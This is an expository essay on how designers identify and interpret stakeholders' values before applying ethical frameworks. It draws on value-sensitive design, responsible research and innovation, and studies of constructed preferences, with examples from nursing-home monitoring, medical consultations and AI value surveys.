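# Identifying and Interpreting Stakeholders' Values Before Applying Ethical Frameworks to Technology Design

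## What value identification is and where it comes in a design project

Value identification means finding out which values a technology puts at stake. It comes early in a design project, before anyone decides which of those values should count or whether the design is ethical. A value is something that a person or group considers important or good and uses to guide action, such as privacy, safety, independence or the company of other people. Products help or hinder these values whether or not their makers intend it. Since the 1990s, computer scientists, philosophers and social researchers have been developing ways to identify them while a design can still change. Designers use interviews, observation, documents and their own reasoning, and even careful designers can get it wrong.

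Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, give the example of an intelligent system for nursing homes that one of them was helping to develop. It was meant to support elderly residents, for instance by detecting that someone had fallen and could not get up. The designers had identified privacy as a value, so they created a virtual model of the room instead of using live camera images. Care staff or relatives could look at the model and learn that a resident was on the floor without seeing a picture of her.

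The designers had overlooked the relatives and staff, who could now follow the resident at all times. This put what Pommeranz and colleagues call a moral burden on them. A daughter who can check on her father at three in the morning, for example, may come to feel that she ought to, and may blame herself if he falls on a night when she slept. Pommeranz and colleagues also raise the possibility that a resident might gladly give up some privacy for better health, more safety or a better life. They offer the whole case as an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than a study of residents and families would be.

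Later research only partly supports the story. In *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, Van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters (2025) reviewed 31 studies of monitoring in nursing homes. Nurses and physicians in those studies noticed peace of mind among relatives, which is close to the opposite of a burden. But relatives also felt responsible for the resident's well-being and feared that the technology would replace human contact, while nursing staff may have feared being blamed for accidents. The evidence is limited because other people supplied some or all of the relatives' views in 7 of the 13 studies that covered relatives, and some or all of the residents' views in 17 of the 20 that covered residents.

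### The basic terms

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a technology or is affected by it. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) calls users direct stakeholders and people who are affected without using the technology indirect stakeholders. In the nursing home, the nurse and the daughter are direct stakeholders because they open the virtual room on a screen. The resident, for whose sake the system exists, is an indirect stakeholder if she never operates it. The label "indirect" therefore doesn't measure how much a person has at stake. Care workers who come into the room are stakeholders too, more obviously so where there are real cameras. *Cameras on beds* (Berridge, Halpern and Levy, 2019) describes in-room cameras in American facilities as a way of calming worries about abuse, so the camera is there to watch the staff as much as the resident.

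A value is a judgement that something is good, whereas a goal is a state that a team can reach and mark as done, such as having an alarm sound within a minute of a fall. Pommeranz and colleagues take this distinction from the cognitive scientists Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi, and point out that violating a value can be morally wrong, while missing a goal is not wrong in itself.

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or show what they value. It is one means of value identification, and designers often need it because people seldom name their values. Pommeranz and colleagues give the example of someone who says it is important to her to be allowed to work at home. When the interviewer asks why, she answers that it lets her decide for herself where to work. Further questions show that she wants to govern herself, which a researcher would call autonomy, though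 she has not used the word. Working at home is the form autonomy takes in her job. Pommeranz and colleagues call a value in a particular setting like this a situated value.

Friedman and colleagues sketch an interview closer to the nursing home case, in which an older person objects to a video surveillance system. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, since then they won't worry about her being alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When the interviewer again asks why, she says that she might have a new friend and that this is not the family's business. If this is what privacy means to a resident, the virtual room may fail to protect it. The model hides her face and body, but if it also shows a second figure in the room every Tuesday afternoon, her family will soon ask who is visiting.

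Her answer also contains a value tension, where serving one value makes it harder to serve another. She wants her family not to worry, but she also wants to control what they know. Tensions also arise between people. In the studies that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed, relatives often put a resident's safety above privacy and freedom of movement, while academics tended to put freedom of movement above security. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a tension as a limit on the range of workable designs rather than as a choice between the two values.

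An ethical framework is a moral theory or set of principles for judging what a design ought to do. In 2018, the European initiative AI4People published five principles for AI: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. A designer who applies the principle of autonomy to the fall detector may well conclude that the resident's choices deserve weight. But the designer cannot work out from the principle what the resident would choose, or that she would mind her family knowing about the visitor.

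### Identify, deliberate, decide

Following common practice in applied ethics, Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, divide the ethical work on an innovation into at least three steps. People first identify the values at stake, then deliberate about which to realise, to what extent and how, and finally decide how to proceed. Justification means arguing that a value ought to guide the design, regardless of who holds it. It belongs to the later steps because a value can be at stake for someone even if it ought not to guide the design.

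In the nursing home, the first step identified privacy as a value, along with safety, which was the reason for building a fall detector. A virtual room seems to serve both, so deliberating about them led easily to a decision. The reasoning about these two values was sound, but people can only weigh values that someone has identified. Nobody had identified the burden on relatives, so it was never weighed against safety.

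Misreading a value does a different kind of damage. The team can deliberate well and decide sensibly but still build the wrong thing. Designers who take privacy to mean "no live images" will weigh and satisfy that requirement and consider the matter closed, but the resident with the new friend will find that they have protected something she cared about less. Designers may also identify the right value but misjudge how much it matters to someone, such as a resident who would happily trade some privacy for a quicker rescue.

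In data-driven systems, the decision often takes the form of a number. Pommeranz and colleagues cite work by Kraemer and colleagues on software that looks for diseased cells in medical images. Because the software will sometimes be wrong, the designer has to set a threshold that allows either more missed disease or more false alarms, and designers with different values would set it differently. A fall detector needs a similar threshold. A very sensitive setting will seem obviously right to a team that has identified only safety as a value, because a few needless alarms seem better than leaving someone on the floor all night. But Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues found that false alarms and other faults added to nurses' workload and made them less attentive to alarms, and staff went back to relying on what they already knew of residents' routines. A team that left nurses out when identifying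 values could therefore lose some of the safety it wanted.

Designers can move back and forth between the three steps. A relative may bring up a forgotten value during the deliberation, and Friedman and colleagues observe that unexpected values and tensions often emerge once a system is in use. They recommend making software flexible enough to respond. The developers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, did this by choosing an architecture that made it easier to add new indicators and models. A mistake in the first step can therefore be corrected later, though this is likely to be harder, since a family that has come to count on its view of the room will object to losing it.

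### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying stakeholders' values within technical projects. *About VSD*, a web page by the method's developers, dates it to the 1990s and describes its purpose as accounting for human values in a principled and systematic way throughout the design process. Designers using it go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

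Conceptual investigations consist of reasoning and reading. The team lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, works out how the technology might benefit or harm each group, and matches those benefits and harms to values. It then writes a short working definition of each important value, often with help from the philosophical literature, and looks for tensions between values. Empirical investigations study people in the setting where they will encounter the technology, and may use any social science method, such as interviews, surveys or observation. In technical investigations, the team studies which properties of the technology support or hinder a value, or designs a new system to support one. For the fall detector, the conceptual work would include asking how constant access might affect relatives. The empirical work would involve talking to residents, families and night staff. The technical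 work would compare what a camera, a virtual room and a simple alarm each reveal, and to whom.

A project in which researchers showed a live outdoor scene on large displays in windowless offices illustrates why a team needs more than one kind of investigation. Friedman and colleagues report that the displays may have physiological benefits for the office workers, who are the direct stakeholders. The people walking through the scene are indirect stakeholders, and the camera may intrude on their privacy and security, especially if they are women. If the researchers had taken measurements only inside the offices, they would have found the benefit but missed the intrusion.

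These investigations are different ways of gathering evidence. They do not match identifying, deliberating and deciding one to one, and all of them can help to identify values. Pommeranz and colleagues trace the mistake about the fall detector to the conceptual investigations, and they worry more generally that researchers who fix their concepts early and rigidly may miss other values when stakeholders raise them. They recommend more active empirical work with stakeholders. That is sensible advice, but we cannot tell from the case whether interviews would have caught the problem. A daughter who has never been able to watch her father's room around the clock may not foresee what it would be like, and Pommeranz and colleagues list the difficulty of imagining a new technology among the obstacles to the method.

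### Responsible research and innovation

A design team can practise value-sensitive design on a single product. Responsible research and innovation is a broader programme in policy and research that aims to align innovation with society's values from the start. Boenink and Kudina describe it as a change in who deals with moral questions. Under the older arrangement, politicians and citizens set rough limits, for example through funding priorities, and scientists and developers were expected only to try to reduce the main foreseeable risks within those limits. Under the newer one, the people who take part in an innovation or may be affected by it deliberate about which values it should serve.

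Boenink and Kudina compare two influential versions. René von Schomberg (2011) starts from values that European countries have already agreed on in the European Union's rights charter and treaty, among them safety, privacy, sustainability, quality of life and gender equality. Public debate then helps settle trade-offs, such as how much loss of privacy is acceptable. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten (2013) instead describe a process with four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. They name hardly any values themselves, and the stakeholders who take part are supposed to supply them.

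With Von Schomberg's version, the makers of the fall detector would have known from the start to consider privacy and safety. The strain on a daughter might fit under quality of life, but only if somebody thought of it. With Stilgoe and colleagues' version, the daughter would probably have taken part in the discussions. Boenink and Kudina worry that Stilgoe and colleagues do not discuss how she would know which of her values the system affects, and that readers may conclude that she can simply say which ones.

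### Two shortcuts

Boenink and Kudina describe two ways researchers and designers cut the first step short. One is to start from a value list, a set of named values chosen before studying the stakeholders. The other is to assume that everyone involved understands a stakeholder's value words in the same way. Boenink and Kudina trace both to the habit of treating values as ready-made things, a view that is disputed.

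Both shortcuts save time, and a list can also help careful researchers organize their material. Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues sorted their findings under nineteen values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues, which other researchers have tested in many cultures. They found benevolence, security and self-direction across the stakeholder groups, but the groups gave these values different meanings. For the nursing staff, security had a lot to do with preventing falls and getting prompt alerts. For residents, it included feeling that staff heard them and having a coded door that kept other residents from walking into their rooms by mistake.

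## Deciding what kind of thing a value is

A nurse who wants prompt fall alerts and a resident who wants a coded door both care about security. On the entity view, security is a ready-made thing they both have, and a researcher only needs to look it up or ask for it. On the practice-based view, "security" is a word that sums up what each of them does and how each judges the results, so the researcher still has to work out what it means to each of them. A team's view of what values are affects where it looks for them and when it thinks it has finished looking, but many people never state their view. Elliott and Korf (2024), in *Values in Science*, found that much of the writing on values in science uses different concepts of value without making the differences clear. They suggest choosing the concept that best fits the purpose.

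### The argument against ready-made values

Boenink and Kudina arrive at the practice-based view by asking where the two main versions of responsible research and innovation get their values. Von Schomberg holds that innovation should be ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He calls these three broad criteria normative anchor points and uses the European Union's charter and treaty to give them content. The texts also give the criteria an authority that doesn't depend on particular stakeholders' preferences. European politicians agreed on these values and could change them, but a project team finds them already settled.

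Stilgoe and colleagues leave the choice of values almost entirely to the people who take part. Boenink and Kudina argue that both this approach and taking values from a treaty encourage the team to assume that values already exist, ready to be found.

They partly blame grammar, following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Because "privacy" and "autonomy" are nouns, people assume they name things. But people learn what privacy means by valuing it in particular situations, for instance by minding one intrusion but not another. The noun summarizes that activity, so a team that starts from the noun skips the work of finding out how people value privacy in those situations.

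This argument concerns how people find out about values and leaves open what values ultimately are. Philosophers usually read Plato as holding that justice exists whether or not anyone recognizes it, while Nietzsche held that value depends on the person judging. Boenink and Kudina take no side, but say that even if Plato was right, people usually come to know values by dealing with the world. So someone who believes that certain values are objectively right can still accept the practice-based view as a guide to identifying values.

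The entity view makes both shortcuts look reasonable, because if privacy is one fixed thing, it is enough to find it on a list or hear a resident mention it. Boenink and Kudina add that the entity view also hides some ways of resolving conflicts. A team that treats safety and privacy as fixed can only rank them or trade some of one for the other. If the team instead asks what privacy means in this nursing home, it may learn that the resident mainly wants to keep private who visits her. A detector that sends an alert after a fall and shows the family nothing at other times might then give her both safety and privacy.

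The criticism is not entirely fair to Von Schomberg, because people could hardly hold the public debate he wants about how much privacy to give up without discussing what privacy means. Boenink and Kudina object only to what Stilgoe and colleagues leave unsaid. When Boenink and Kudina reviewed articles in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* up to the end of 2018, they found that most authors seemed to take values for granted as things "out there". But some of those who used Stilgoe and colleagues' framework clearly saw how hard it is to identify values. The entity view is therefore a habit that careful researchers can avoid within an existing approach.

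### Dewey's account of valuing

The alternative comes mainly from John Dewey, an American philosopher of the pragmatist school, which ties ideas closely to their practical consequences. As Boenink and Kudina present Dewey, valuing is part of how people respond to their surroundings. Someone considers an action, guesses whether it will turn out well, and learns from the result. Guesses that keep proving right turn into habits, protocols and laws, and people give them names such as honesty or autonomy. Others can use the name as a starting point, but it can't settle the next case, because that case may differ in a small but crucial way. Dewey therefore preferred to speak of "ends in view", the aims people have in a particular situation.

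On this account, most valuing happens without reflection. Boenink and Kudina give the example of people who drive to work every day out of habit, without deciding each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. The habit may have begun because there was no public transport between home and work. They use the example to show that an observer often has to infer values from actions, but it also shows how easily the inference can go wrong. Someone who saw only the daily drive might conclude that these people love comfort, even if they started driving only because there was no bus. To avoid this mistake, an observer has to find out how the habit started and what else the drivers could have done.

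### Three tasks in a consulting room

Boenink and Kudina describe values as lived, interactive and changing. Values are lived because people realize them in what they do, often without naming them. They are interactive because people's surroundings shape them and they shape the surroundings in turn. For each feature, the researcher has to interpret both the present practice and how a new technology might change it.

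| Values are | Task | Questions about the practice now | Questions about a new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived | Describe | Which values do people act on here? What do these values mean here, compared with other settings and with the abstract word? | How might it change what these values mean or how much they count? |
| Interactive | Explain | What problem does the routine answer? Why does it fit the situation, or fail to? | What would it change in the routine or the situation, and would the two still fit? |
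| Changing | Trace the history | How and why did the routine get its present form and meaning? | What further changes can we imagine? |

Patient autonomy is a good test because it seems settled. Many countries require doctors by law to respect it, and most doctors now start with that aim. Boenink and Kudina imagine a Mr. Smith who sees his doctor for the third week in a row about a minor complaint. The doctor can't tell from the law how to respect his autonomy. It might mean giving him the referral he asks for or finding out what he is really worried about. The question becomes harder if the insurance company has installed a patient information system that severely limits treatment options.

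For the descriptive task, a researcher could sit in on consultations like this one and note whether the doctor mentions treatments the system leaves out. If doctors regularly do, autonomy in this practice includes knowing about options the patient can't have. The researcher would also look for values that nobody names. A doctor who keeps glancing at the clock may be limiting Mr. Smith's time out of fairness to the people in the waiting room.

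Boenink and Kudina work through this example only for the descriptive task. The philosopher Douglas MacLean's account of informed consent, which Slovic (1995) summarizes in *The Construction of Preference*, is useful for the other two. MacLean describes a model of shared decision-making in which the physician advises and the patient has primary responsibility for the choice. The model respects the patient's autonomy in difficult and momentous decisions, and it protects the physician from being accused of imposing an unwanted treatment. This helps with the explanatory task because it identifies the problems that the routine addresses.

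Boenink and Kudina suggest asking which "exemplary situation" a routine suits best and which departures from it make people uneasy. For example, they ask what kind of patient, family and relationship with the physician best suited the Dutch rules on euthanasia. For shared decision-making, the ideal case might be a patient who has a week to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Mr. Smith's situation is very different. His doctor could carefully explain his options and their risks and still not help him, because he may not have come to choose between treatments.

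A new technology can make a routine suit patients even less well. Boenink and Kudina ask which patients and doctors would be well served by a system that monitors the body continuously and uses an algorithm to predict health problems. Now, Mr. Smith comes to the doctor because something bothers him. With a monitor, the doctor may telephone a patient who feels well, and the patient will have to decide what to do about an illness she doesn't have and may never get. A routine of giving her all the information might frighten her more than it helps her choose.

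MacLean's contrast with an older model helps with the historical task. Patients used to delegate authority to the physician, so someone who left everything to a trusted doctor was doing what patients normally did. Today the same person may seem to be giving up her autonomy. A design team that knows this history will be slower to conclude that a patient who says "you decide, doctor" has no views of her own. It may also find it easier to imagine patients handing the decision to a program, much as earlier patients handed it to the doctor.

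None of this shows that shared decision-making is right. Boenink and Kudina leave that question to the later, deliberative stages, because a routine can fit its circumstances well and still be unjust to someone.

### How technology changes values

Technology is one of the main things that unsettle moral routines. Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding called the way morality and technology change each other "technomoral change". Kudina's *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023) develops the idea as "value dynamism". A technology can confirm what people already mean by a value or shift the emphasis from one value to another. It can also challenge the usual definition and make a new one possible, as when people redefined privacy while getting used to Google Glass.

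Kudina gives the example of glass office doors, which lead people to expect transparency at work and value privacy less, and employees start to watch their own behavior. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that the way a fetus appears on an ultrasound screen affects how parents think about its future and what they feel responsible for. These examples make it plausible that technology changes values, but they don't show how much of a change comes from the technology. A firm that installs glass doors may well have adopted a new style of management in the same year, which could also have changed what its employees value.

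Designers judge a product by what a value means today, but the product may change that meaning. After five years with the virtual room, families might come to believe that a good daughter checks on her father every night. A team that surveyed them before and after would get different answers, and both could be correct. Kudina connects this problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what its effects will be, and by the time people know them, it is hard to change. If the values used to judge those effects are also changing, a team can't rely on one round of research before launch and has to study people's values again once they are using the product.

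### Constructed preferences

Psychologists who study decisions also came to doubt that people have ready-made answers. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) said researchers took it as an article of faith that people have fairly well-defined opinions about what is desirable. If people do, careful questioning is a neutral way to measure those opinions. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that survey research, economics and other fields that elicit values start from considerably different assumptions about what values are.

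Much of the evidence comes from experiments on preference reversals, which Slovic reviews. In one of them, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average each bet is worth 9 chips:

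- Safer bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9
- Riskier bet: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9

People chose the safer bet and the riskier bet about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

Slovic explains that when people price a bet, they tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, while when they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chances of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections and flaws that might make the result irrelevant to economics. They designed experiments to address these and still found preference reversals.

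Other experiments are closer to what designers mean by values. In a study by Julie Irwin and colleagues, people chose between better air quality and a better computer and also put a price on each. About 41% chose the clean air but gave the computer the higher price. Slovic suggests that people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler, whereas a computer brings familiar prices to mind. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the program that saved more lives. A team asking families about a fall detector could likewise get different answers by asking which system they would choose and by asking what each is worth to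 them.

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Questions about new technology often fit that description. The experiments therefore support Boenink and Kudina in rejecting the idea that stakeholders can simply report what they value. The experiments give much less support to the claim that values are found in practices, because the experimenters saw answers change within a session when they reworded a question, while Dewey was writing about habits that people form over years. The experiments also don't show that watching people reveals their values more accurately than asking them.

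The findings are also compatible with a modest version of the entity view. According to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people construct specific preferences from more basic values. A supporter of the entity view can say that the basic values are ready-made and that people improvise only how they apply them. Some evidence supports this. Many respondents in *Preference classes in society for coastal marine protected areas* knew little about marine protected areas, but their answers were not arbitrary, since those who cared more about the environment were more likely to want a ban on fishing that might damage the seafloor.

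Answers can also become stable. For *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, Alan Shiell and colleagues asked 92 Australians to value states of health three times in five weeks. Agreement between each person's answers was 0.55, which counts as reasonable reliability. A few people's answers varied a lot, but this had no important effect on the group values. In the betting experiments, researchers eventually eliminated reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A design team can ask people more than once, but it can't give them much feedback on a product that doesn't exist yet.

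If people construct their answers during questioning, the questioner helps shape them. MacLean concludes that a physician who explains the options is helping to form the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating her. Researchers who elicit values are in much the same position. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that designers of surveys about environmental values should work like architects rather than archaeologists, building an answer that people can defend instead of uncovering one that already exists.

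### Objections to the practice-based view

One objection to the practice-based view is that it favors the present, since nobody yet has a practice with a new technology that a researcher could study. Boenink and Kudina reply that the other approaches also have trouble with new technologies, because old principles may not fit new situations and stakeholders struggle with questions about things they hardly know. They suggest using existing practices as a baseline for judging what might change. Trials, such as those in clinical research, let a researcher watch people use a technology before it spreads. When there is no trial, the researcher can study the promises and fears about a technology and how people connect them with their own experience.

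Trials seem the most useful of these, because a daughter who has used the virtual room for two months knows things she could not have told anyone beforehand. But a trial needs something that works, and by then the developers may have made their most important choices. Researchers can study promises and fears much earlier, though they are then again asking people about something they haven't used. Boenink and Kudina admit that it is harder in such studies to stay rigorous and avoid uncontrolled speculation.

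Another objection is that the practice-based approach gives experts too much say, since it treats stakeholders as an important but not necessarily the best source of information about their own values. Boenink and Kudina answer that no method gives direct access to values, because whoever sets up a meeting or survey influences the results. They prefer to make the expert's role visible and to have experts and stakeholders go back and forth until their understandings come closer, an idea they take from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. They also stress that the expert only identifies values and gets no special say over which ones should guide the innovation.

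The point about surveys and meetings is right, and the experiments on preferences support it. The separation between identifying values and justifying them is less reassuring, because whoever identifies values also influences the decision. Nobody will weigh a value that the expert has left out. Suppose a researcher concludes from watching consultations that doctors value speed over autonomy, and the doctors deny it. Further conversation may lead them to agree, but Boenink and Kudina do not say whose interpretation should be used if it doesn't.

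The practical objection is that studying practices takes a lot of work and produces detailed findings about a few cases, which policymakers may find hard to use. Boenink and Kudina largely accept this, but answer that the detail is also a benefit and that the alternatives have drawbacks too. This is their weakest reply, because a team with a fixed budget needs to know whether the extra detail is worth the cost. They describe no project in which researchers tried the approaches side by side, so we can't learn from their paper how often a study of practice reveals an important value that a treaty or a good discussion would not.

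### Choosing an approach

Boenink and Kudina recommend keeping the other views alongside the practice-based one and choosing among them according to a project's starting position, aims and resources. If an innovation is supposed to correct a situation that most people consider morally wrong, a design team can use values from treaties to identify where the situation falls short and to set minimum requirements. For example, if nursing home staff are locking residents in their rooms at night, the team can start from the right to liberty without months of observation. If a practice is largely acceptable but imperfect, as in the consulting room, studying it is more likely to reveal the subtler changes that a technology would bring.

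They say less about when stakeholder deliberation is the best choice, noting only that it too can help to set minimum requirements. The research on preferences suggests that deliberation works better when people know the technology or something similar, or can learn about it as they talk. It can also correct a misleading impression from a questionnaire. *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue* describes a project on automated vehicles in which survey scores for safety varied widely, which suggested that people would argue about it. Workshop participants instead agreed on safety immediately and spent their time on other values, such as traffic flow and self-determination. However, the participants were engineering students, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

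Projects can also combine approaches, as European policy has done for years. *Innovating Innovation* (de Saille, 2015) describes a European Commission framework that promised both innovation in line with European social values and public involvement at every stage. Boenink and Kudina cite AI4People as an example of a combined approach, although its authors did not describe it that way. They see the treaty-based approach in its five principles and its claim to offer a European way of developing AI. They see the stakeholder approach mainly in its twenty recommendations, which encourage deliberation in particular settings and are presented as a "living document", open to revision.

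In their reading, the practice-based element is that the authors arrived at the principles by analyzing current and expected uses of AI and the opportunities and risks these bring. Four of the principles are familiar from medical ethics, and the authors reinterpreted them for AI. They added explicability because the workings of AI systems are often invisible or unintelligible to almost everyone. Explicability is the best evidence for this reading, since the authors would not have found it in an existing list.

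Even so, the practice-based part of AI4People is limited. Analyzing opportunities and risks is very different from studying a practice from within, which Boenink and Kudina recommend elsewhere in their paper. The people consulted on the framework were twelve experts from civil society, universities, business, the media and the leadership of the EU. A hospital that adopted the five principles would know that it owes patients an explanation when an algorithm predicts that they will fall ill, but it would still have to find out from its own doctors and patients what kind of explanation would be useful to Mr. Smith.

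## Choosing whose values to look for

A hospital that wants to give patients useful explanations has to decide which patients to ask, and whether to ask anyone else. The usual method is stakeholder analysis, in which the team lists everyone connected to a technology, then chooses some of them for closer study.

### How to do a stakeholder analysis

The team begins by listing roles, because it seldom knows the individual people at this stage. It can find these roles by following the system from purchase to daily use and asking who pays for it, who operates it, whose data it needs, who acts on its results and who has to do extra work. For the nursing home's fall detector, the list would start with the resident, her daughter and the night nurse, then expand to less obvious roles, such as the manager who buys the system and any people whose recorded falls the developers used to train the software.

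The team then separates direct stakeholders from indirect ones. Developers tend to meet the users of their product anyway, so this step mainly helps by drawing attention to everyone else. A stakeholder's label can change with the design. For example, a resident who gets a button to switch off the detector becomes a direct stakeholder.

Next, the team marks people who have several roles. A nurse whose own mother lives in the home may answer differently depending on which role the interviewer asks about. Such overlaps can be common. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people, most of whom knew the American child welfare system as parents or workers. Ten of them, including an agency administrator, said that a child welfare agency had investigated them and that they also had training or experience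 in child social work.

People who supply data are easy to leave out. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, including data workers, activists and researchers. One woman had moderated gruesome war videos for pay without realizing that her work was training an AI system. A volunteer moderator knew that developers were using her online community's data, but she could withdraw only by leaving the community. A third woman stopped labeling data because of a task with photographs of border crossings, and later became an activist. The interviewers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they may have heard more complaints than they would have from a random sample. One data worker, a mental health expert who could refuse distressing material,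 was happy with her work.

Few teams can study every group on such a list, so the last step is to choose among them. In value-sensitive design, researchers should concentrate on "key" stakeholders, those the technology will affect significantly, but must decide for themselves who qualifies.

### The judgements behind the choice

The definition of a stakeholder excludes almost no one, because a widely used system affects nearly everyone to some degree. For a general AI model, the list of stakeholder roles has no natural end, which is one reason to sample the public instead. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined cases to reveal the judgements researchers make when they narrow the list.

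Their cases concern software that predicts whether a convicted defendant will offend again, which judges use in sentencing. The judge is a stakeholder, but so is the owner of a for-profit prison, who will earn more if the software overestimates the risk and more people go to prison. The definition does not exclude him, though most designers would balk at giving him a say.

The definition can also leave out people with a good claim. Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected but who lives light-years away. The alien has the authority to decide whether courts may use the software, but it isn't a stakeholder because nothing on Earth can affect it. Counting an ordinary legislator as a stakeholder because he might one day be a defendant would make everyone in society a stakeholder, and it might make a corrupt legislator a more central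 stakeholder than an honest one.

Ajmani and colleagues test two alternatives. One counts only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. The other keeps the broad definition but prioritizes members of marginalized groups, such as a defendant from a racial minority. The obligation test is less precise than it looks. The argument for excluding the prison owner rests on the undefended premise that there is no special obligation to him, and the argument for including the alien doesn't explain why an election creates an obligation. Researchers still have to judge who counts, but they now have to state that judgement as a premise, which others can dispute.

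A team need not value every stakeholder's perspective, although all these cases also assume that it should. It can interview the prison owner, learn that he profits from long sentences and give that interest no weight. The interview may still be useful because it shows the team who would welcome software that errs on the side of prison. The broad definition is therefore good enough for making the list, but the team needs separate reasons for narrowing it. It can ask who stands to lose most, to whom it owes something and whom earlier projects have ignored. These may be different people, so the team should record which reason it used and whom it left out.

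### Do different groups give different answers?

The choice would matter less if everyone had the same priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 Americans. After the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, 607, 140 and 516 remained. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI in general. They also rated values in four scenarios, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

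In the representative sample, 76% included safety among the five values they chose, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also tended to rate the values as less important in the scenarios. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy, and privacy ahead of performance. They disagreed most about whether to put fairness ahead of performance. The representative sample split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness.

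About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups viewed fairness. People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, so a team that recruits them to speak up for fairness may find that they don't. The scenario, the respondent's group and personal characteristics such as age and politics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how people rated each value, so one or two people can't represent a whole group.

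The survey is now dated, since it came out before ChatGPT and all four scenarios were about software that makes predictions. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter. They did not ask respondents what they meant by the values or which others they would have added. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), which reports interviews with practitioners about AI agents, adds that the survey gave little information about why respondents put some values first.

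Later surveys cast doubt on the finding about fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, four of which compared how practitioners prioritize different values. Privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues and in one from 2023, but lower in surveys from 2024 and 2025. Deng and colleagues think differences in context and sampling are the likely reason. Only 9 of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

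A larger survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 about their hopes and worries instead of having them rank values. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More of the public than the experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken human connection (57% versus 37%) and lead to job losses (56% versus 25%). Neither human connection nor work was among the 12 values in the 2022 survey. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias.

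In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, three-quarters of the experts said that AI designers consider men's views at least somewhat well, but only 44% said this of women's views. Women experts were far less likely than men to think that designers account well for women's perspectives. A team that wants to know whether it has left a group out should therefore ask members of that group.

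Asking a language model to answer for the public may save money, but the answers can mostly repeat the practitioners' own priorities. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave the 2022 survey's tasks to a range of models. The eight most consistent models chose the same top five values as the practitioners, including fairness where the American public chose performance. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

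### Asking families as well as agencies

Many American child welfare agencies use predictive risk models. The software uses government records, such as earlier reports about a family, to estimate the likelihood of some indirect sign of abuse or neglect. Workers see the estimate when making decisions such as whether to investigate. Agencies say they want more accurate and consistent decisions, and a team that asked only agencies would probably identify accuracy, consistency and child safety as the values at stake.

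Stapleton and colleagues ran their seven workshops independently of any agency. Most participants were caseworkers or parents with experience of the child protection system, and two workshops were for parents only, to reduce the risk of conflict and power imbalances. The researchers asked what an ideal system would achieve and whether agencies should use predictive models at all. Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about current models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed.

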